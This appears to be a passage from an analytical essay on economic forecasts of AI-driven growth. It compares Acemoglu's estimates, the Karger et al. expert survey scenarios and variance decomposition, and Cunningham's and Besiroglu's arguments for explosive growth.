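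In growth theory, growth depends on research in general, and AI research is a small part of that. For the large forecast to hold, ideas for better crops, drugs and engines must also come faster, and Acemoglu assumes AI will have no large effect on this within ten years. AI use in research is spreading. Bogaart and colleagues report that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as much as specialized tools such as AlphaFold, for tasks including literature reviews, writing and coding. Wider use does not show how many more discoveries result. Cunningham suggests watching long-running measures of technical efficiency, such as transistor density, corn yields and data compression, which he expects to improve faster once AI becomes useful. If dozens of these measures sped up together, that would be much better evidence of faster idea production than a count of papers or users.

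### What the remaining tasks do to growth

Bottlenecks matter much more for a forecast of explosive growth than for Acemoglu's, and METR's study provides only limited evidence against them. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. But an AI company is about the easiest place to avoid bottlenecks, because its work is almost all digital, its staff know the models well, and they need no license or planning permission to use them on their own code.

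Even in that setting, some tasks remain difficult for models. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run. If experiments limit the pace of research, many more suggestions would speed it up very little.

The same problem affects growth from machines that keep improving. Suppose AI does tasks worth half of GDP, and their cost falls by 20 percent a year. In the first year this adds about ten points to growth. After about six years the tasks cost a quarter as much, and with an elasticity of 0.5 they make up only a third of all costs. The same 20 percent fall then adds less than seven points, and the contribution keeps shrinking. To keep adding ten points a year, AI must take over new tasks while it improves at the old ones.

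### What would move a forecaster

| What to watch | Evidence for about 1 percent in a decade | Evidence for double-digit growth |
|---|---|---|
| Real jobs, graded as Epoch AI grades its own | Models keep falling short of the employee standard | Models meet it on most office tasks, and robots do the same in repair, building and care |
| Human time left in a task | Checking uses up much of the saving | Minutes are enough for a day's work |
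| Use inside firms | AI stays in a few functions | AI does a large share of total working hours |
| Capital's share of income | Stays near its present level | Rises steadily across many industries |
| Technologies outside software | Improve at their old rates | Speed up together |

The first rows should change before the last ones. A model has to do a job properly before a firm will reorganize around it, and the firm has to reorganize before income shifts toward the owners of machines. Financial markets could react earlier. Cunningham cites an argument by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish that real interest rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI. Rates had not risen when he wrote in October 2025, but asset prices are hard to interpret and investors can be wrong.

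As of late 2026, Acemoglu's assumptions look too pessimistic about what AI can do in an office and what it costs, but much more reasonable about how deeply firms use it. A forecaster could fairly move from his 0.66 percent toward the several percent that Aghion and Bunel expect. Forecasting 18 or 30 percent a year would require evidence about robots and about returns on machines throughout the economy, and the research speed-up at one AI company doesn't provide either.

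The large forecasts would look less plausible if AI met professional standards on most work and was widely used for several years, but productivity still grew at its usual rate. That would suggest much stronger bottlenecks than GATE assumes. Today's slow adoption is weaker evidence against those forecasts, because the reason could be that AI isn't good enough yet.

Small effects of AI on growth will be slow to show up in productivity statistics. If annual TFP growth varies by about one percentage point from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI, a ten-year average still has a margin of error of about 0.6 points in either direction. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points a year would be too small to detect, and Aghion and Bunel's 0.7 would be barely detectable, while ten extra points would show up in the first year.

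## Do experts agree on growth once they assume the same AI?

Forecasters may disagree about how a given AI would affect the economy, as well as about what AI will be able to do. Two people could then expect the same robots and scientific breakthroughs and still forecast very different growth. If forecasters disagree only about what AI will be able to do, better evidence about AI should bring their growth forecasts together.

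Cunningham took the first view in November 2025, writing alongside his table of forecasts that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". He thought forecasters differed mainly over how fast AI would improve, and much less over its current economic effect, how quickly firms would adopt it, or how well AI services could replace human ones. One reason was that many economists' low forecasts effectively hold AI fixed, so they don't cover the effects of much better AI. He also found it hard to see how anyone could expect AGI soon and slow growth afterward, so people who forecast slow growth presumably don't expect AGI soon.

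The first reason fits Acemoglu, who says that huge productivity gains from automation would require something close to AGI. The second is a guess about what other people believe, and at least one economist, Clancy, doesn't fit it. In a 2023 debate, he and Besiroglu discussed the same AI but gave very different odds of explosive growth. Clancy agreed that such AI would be transformative and that growth had sped up before. But he pointed out that economists don't usually attribute those accelerations, or the rapid catch-up of East Asian countries, to a sudden increase in intelligence.

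Ordinary polls of economists can't settle the question, because they don't specify what AI respondents should assume. The Kent Clark Center's *AI and Growth*, a poll from late 2025, asked economists in the US and Europe whether AI would substantially raise the growth of income per person over the next ten years. Weighted by confidence, 46 percent of the US panel agreed, 47 percent were uncertain and 8 percent disagreed. The European results were almost the same. Acemoglu disagreed, because he thought the necessary applications "aren't around yet" and organizations would need time to adopt them. Olivier Blanchard agreed, and thought AI would probably add at least half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, but someone who expected 30 percent growth would also have agreed.

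### Three versions of 2030

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tested Cunningham's claim by describing the AI to participants before asking them about growth. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the US public. Participants were paid, and the survey took them eight hours on average.

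Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030 and gave the odds of each.

| Scenario | Software | Robots and vehicles | Economists' average odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI handles half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | Robots can unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
| Moderate | AI handles almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Robots do dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can | 47.4% |
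| Rapid | AI surpasses all freelance programmers | Robots can help in any home or factory | 14.0% |

In the rapid scenario, AI also surpasses paralegals and customer service agents and completes years of research in months or days. A capability counted only if AI could match people's current cost and reliability. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people used it, and that regulation or practical difficulties might delay its use.

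Respondents then forecast US growth in each scenario, and also gave an unconditional forecast that took account of everything they believed. These are the medians, as average annual GDP growth:

| Group | 2025–29, unconditional | 2025–29, rapid | 2045–49, unconditional | 2045–49, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
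| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

No group's median forecast is close to 30 percent a year. Over 20 years, an economy doubles at 3.5 percent annual growth and grows 190-fold at 30 percent. The AI experts' forecasts vary widely, however. If progress is rapid, a quarter of these experts forecast growth of at least 10 percent a year for the late 2040s, while the top quarter of economists forecast at least 4.5 percent.

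The economists expected TFP to grow 2.0 percent a year up to 2030 with rapid AI progress and 1.0 percent with slow progress. That difference of one percentage point is about 15 times what Acemoglu expects AI to add each year.

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, but only about 3 percent finished the survey. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted the answers to correct for this. Only two came from the list of famous economists, such as Nobel laureates. The results are therefore better evidence about economists who study AI, growth and technology than about the best-known economists in the debate.

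### What the economists pictured

In their other answers, the economists described an economy where people still do much of the work. Even with rapid progress, they expected workers to use generative AI for only 24 percent of working hours in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050. They put unemployment at 6 percent in 2050 and labor's share of income at 45 percent, down from about 55 percent. In the models of explosive growth, labor's share falls toward zero as machines replace workers.

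They did expect a large fall in the share of adults working or looking for work, from about 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050. They also expected labor productivity to grow 4.0 percent a year, half a point faster than GDP, which implies that total hours worked would shrink. Some of the benefit of better technology would therefore go into working less.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same survey, gives the economists' reasons. Many compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned shortages of energy and chips, the years needed to build power plants and robot factories, trade wars, or an aging population. Some doubted that a developed country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

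Most of these reasons concern the economy around the AI, which counts against Cunningham's claim. Slow adoption would limit growth even if the AI could do everything in the description. The weak links in Jones and Tonetti's model are harder to classify, because they could be tasks that AI can't do or tasks that firms haven't yet reorganized.

### Changing the odds or the growth rates

A simple calculation shows which of the economists' beliefs keeps their forecast low. For 2025–29, their median growth rates were 2.0 percent in the slow scenario, 2.6 percent in the moderate one and 3.3 percent in the rapid one. Weighted by their odds, these average to

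$$0.386 \times 2.0 + 0.474 \times 2.6 + 0.140 \times 3.3 \approx 2.5 \text{ percent}$$

which matches their unconditional forecast. Now change one belief at a time.

| Odds of rapid progress | Growth if progress is rapid | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| 100% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 14% | 30% | 6.2% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% |

If these economists were certain of rapid AI progress, their growth forecast would rise by only 0.8 percentage points. If they instead expected rapid progress to bring explosive growth, but thought it no more likely than they do now, their forecast would rise by 3.7 points. Raising it from 2.5 percent to 30 percent would require changing both beliefs.

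The calculation is approximate because it combines average probabilities with median growth rates, and a group's medians may not be consistent with each other the way one person's forecasts would be. For the AI experts, the same method gives 2.8 percent, while their median unconditional forecast was 2.5 percent.

The same approach can separate the two groups' reasons for disagreeing about the late 2040s.

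| | Economists' growth rates | AI experts' growth rates |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' odds | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| AI experts' odds | 2.6% | 3.7% |

Swapping the two groups' odds of rapid AI progress changes the growth forecast very little, because the AI experts' odds were only slightly higher, at 16 percent, while swapping their growth rates adds a full percentage point. So on average the two groups expect similar AI progress but disagree about its effect on growth.

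A second survey had similar results. In February 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly polls experts on AI, asked a shorter version of the questions. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent in the main survey, but the median growth forecast up to 2030 was still 2.5 percent. The panel's members were different people, so this doesn't show anyone changing their mind. But it suggests that the main survey's growth forecasts would have changed little if the economists had answered later in 2026, after more evidence of fast AI progress.

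### Splitting up the variance

Karger and colleagues also measured how much individual economists disagreed. They used each economist's median growth forecast, a low forecast that the economist gave growth a 10 percent chance of falling below, and a high forecast that the economist gave it a 10 percent chance of exceeding. From these they estimated a full range of outcomes for each economist and combined the ranges.

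The variance of the combined forecasts measures how widely they spread around their average. Some of it is uncertainty in each economist's own mind, and some is disagreement between economists. Each part can concern either which scenario will happen or what growth will be in a given scenario. For growth up to 2030, the four parts are:

| | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
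|---|---|---|
| Growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Which scenario occurs | 4.9% | 0.3% |

If Cunningham were right, the figure that came out at 0.3 percent would be large and the one that came out at 16.1 percent would be small. The researchers found the reverse for every group, for both 2030 and 2050, and for other outcomes such as unemployment and inequality.

Percentages of variance exaggerate the contrast, because variance uses squared distances. In percentage points of growth, economists' forecasts for a given scenario typically differed by about 0.6 points. That is still seven times the difference that came from the odds they gave each scenario, which was about 0.08 points. More than four-fifths of the variance comes from neither kind of disagreement, mainly because most economists were very unsure what growth would be even after assuming a scenario.

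However, the 0.3 percent doesn't mean that economists agreed about AI. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it at least 20 percent. Their odds hardly affect the variance because the scenarios lead to such similar growth. The appendix gives a formula for this part of the variance that simplifies to

$$(\text{gap in average growth between scenarios})^2 \times \text{variance of the odds}$$

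The economists expected growth under rapid progress to be only about one percentage point higher than in the other two scenarios, so the different odds they gave the scenarios spread their forecasts by only 0.08 points. If they had kept those odds but all expected 30 percent growth from rapid progress, the gap would have been about 28 points, and the different odds alone would have spread their forecasts by more than two points.

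The same appendix gives an invented example of this. Two forecasters expect growth of 6 and 8 percent from rapid progress and about 2 percent otherwise, but one gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance and the other 40 percent. In this example, disagreement about the odds makes up 11 percent of the variance, and disagreement about growth within scenarios only 3 percent. So Cunningham could be right about people who expect AGI to bring explosive growth and disagree only about when it will arrive, but few economists in the survey's sample belong to that group.

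### How far the survey tests full automation

The scenarios bundle many abilities together, so two people who assumed "rapid" progress may have imagined different AI. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that some of the disagreement they attribute to economics could therefore be about AI. They expect the effect to be small because respondents who departed from the description mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

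That similarity makes it easier to compare respondents, but it makes the survey a weaker test of explosive growth. If AI did all cognitive work for free and robots stayed weak, Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3 would imply a rise in output of 18 to 80 percent, depending on how useful the displaced workers were in other jobs. Spread over 20 years, that is an extra 0.8 to 3 percent a year. The economists' growth forecasts for the late 2040s differ by 1.5 points between rapid and slow AI progress, which is within that range. Economists who privately assumed weak robots may therefore have given reasonable forecasts for a different scenario from the one in the survey.

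Even as written, the rapid scenario does not assume full automation. AI surpasses people at "most" cognitive and physical tasks, and its cost need only match that of human work today. A machine worker that costs as much as a person saves no money at first, so growth would have to come from building many more such workers or making them cheaper. Respondents had to judge how much of that would happen by 2050.

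Timing also lowers the forecasts for 2025–29. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but these forecasts average growth over years when some of those abilities may not exist yet. An average of 3.3 percent could mean four years at 2 percent and a fifth at 8.7 percent. If growth jumped to 30 percent only in the fifth year, the five-year average would be about 7 percent, and the 6.2 percent in the earlier calculation would fall to 3.0. But timing can't explain the forecast of 3.5 percent for the late 2040s, which begin more than a decade after the AI arrives.

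Two choices in the variance calculation also affect how much disagreement it finds. The researchers merged the slow and moderate scenarios, so disagreement about which of those would happen counts as disagreement about economics. The middle half of economists gave slow progress a probability between 17 and 60 percent. Moving 43 percentage points of probability from slow to moderate changes a growth forecast by about a quarter of a point, so the merger could account for some of the 0.6-point spread but probably not most of it. The researchers also capped growth at 10 percent when pooling the forecasts. The cap stops a few extreme answers from dominating the results, but it also means that a forecast of 30 percent growth counts as 10 percent.

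The survey pages also displayed past growth rates prominently, and the researchers suspect that respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to those rates. If so, this would lower the forecasts in every scenario and narrow the gaps between scenarios.

### Cunningham's reply

In *Taking AGI Literally*, a 2026 draft, Cunningham responds to the survey by working out what AGI would do in a standard growth model. He defines AGI as AI that can do every task any human can do, including physical tasks through a robot, and considers the rapid scenario "pretty close" to this. He adds that the scenario describes 2030, leaving another 20 years of progress before 2050.

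He supposes that there are 100 million AI workers in 2030, each equivalent to a person, and that their number doubles every year. He expects there to be roughly that many advanced AI chips by then. If all the AI workers worked in the US, which has about 160 million human workers, the total workforce would grow from 260 million to 360 million in the first year and come close to doubling each year after that.

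Cunningham writes that doubling the workforce would raise GDP by a third. With the labor share of two-thirds that he assumes, it would actually raise GDP by 59 percent, because

$$2^{2/3} \approx 1.59$$

The first year's smaller increase would raise output by about 24 percent, even with no new equipment. He then expects capital to catch up and research to speed up, until GDP roughly doubles every year and the economy runs short of land, energy or minerals. This assumes that a chip can replace any worker. Many of the 100 million would need robots, which someone would first have to build.

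He answers the objection about slow adoption with more arithmetic. In his example, the economy's potential output doubles every year, but actual output closes only about 3.4 percent of the gap each year, a rate that would leave half of a fixed gap after 20 years. After five years, potential output is 32 times its starting level, and closing 3.4 percent of the gap that year adds more than the entire original economy.

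This answer depends heavily on measuring the gap in units of output, as Cunningham does. If output instead closes 3.4 percent of the gap in logarithms, the adoption lag applies to percentage growth and slows the economy much more.

| Year | Growth if the lag applies to units of output | Growth if it applies to logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 2% |
| 2 | 10% | 5% |
| 3 | 21% | 7% |
| 4 | 36% | 9% |
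| 5 | 55% | 12% |

Both versions give much faster growth than the economists forecast, so an ordinary delay in adoption isn't enough to justify 3.5 percent in the late 2040s if potential output doubles every year. But the difference between 12 and 55 percent is a disagreement about economics, because both versions assume the same AI and differ only in their assumption about adoption.

Cunningham says that if some essential task still needs a person, AGI has not arrived, so a forecast that relies on bottlenecks is a forecast about AI. Karger and colleagues would count the same forecast as a view about economics, since the forecaster accepted the same scenario as everyone else. Part of their dispute is therefore about how to classify the tasks AI leaves undone, which the word "most" in the scenario doesn't settle.

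Some respondents might have given moderate forecasts because they thought rapid progress could lead to either a boom or a disaster. Cunningham doubts this, because their low-end forecasts would then be lower when they assumed rapid progress, but they are generally higher. For the late 2040s, the economists' median low-end forecast was 1.0 percent growth assuming rapid progress and 0.4 percent without that assumption.

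Cunningham's draft makes a weaker claim than his November essay did. He now writes that he knows smart people who seem to accept AGI without expecting anything extraordinary to follow, and that he isn't sure whether they mean the same thing by the term.

### Besiroglu on economists' habits

Tamay Besiroglu, who now runs the AI company Mechanize, offered a different explanation at a Stanford seminar in October 2025. According to Alma Mater's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*, he cited a survey in which leading growth economists, including Charles Jones, overwhelmingly expected growth of about 2 percent a year for the next century. Most were 90 percent sure it would stay between 1 and 4 percent. He contrasted them with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who gave a 40 percent chance that by 2040 someone would build a Dyson sphere, a structure around a star that captures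 its energy.

Besiroglu thought economists relied too much on the steady growth since the Second World War, distrusted speculation about abilities nobody had observed, and preferred to study what happens when existing technology gets cheaper and spreads. That last preference is close to Cunningham's point about holding AI fixed. That preference fits Acemoglu's paper but can't explain the survey, where economists responded to a description of much better AI.

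To make the case for fast growth concrete too, he argued that a $50,000 chip performs about as many operations a second as a brain and could, with good enough software, earn back its cost in a year. Productive capacity could then double every year if owners spent everything the chips earned on more chips. With the 20 percent saving rate and the other assumptions in his earlier paper with Erdil, however, machine workers at that price would produce growth of about 13 percent a year before depreciation.

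His point about recent history has better support. Superforecasters cited past growth more often than any other reason for their GDP forecasts, and the public's unconditional forecast up to 2030 was 2.4 percent, the same as average growth over the previous five years.

A survey that Korinek and colleagues published in September 2026 suggests how much this habit could matter. They asked 10,980 US adults when AI would be able to do various cognitive tasks, how widely people would use it and how much it would raise productivity. They then put the median answers into their own growth model, which gave a GDP gain of about 8 percent by 2030, or roughly two extra percentage points of growth a year. The two surveys questioned different people at different times, and another model could give a smaller gain. Still, many people may hold beliefs about AI that imply faster growth than they would forecast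 if asked directly.
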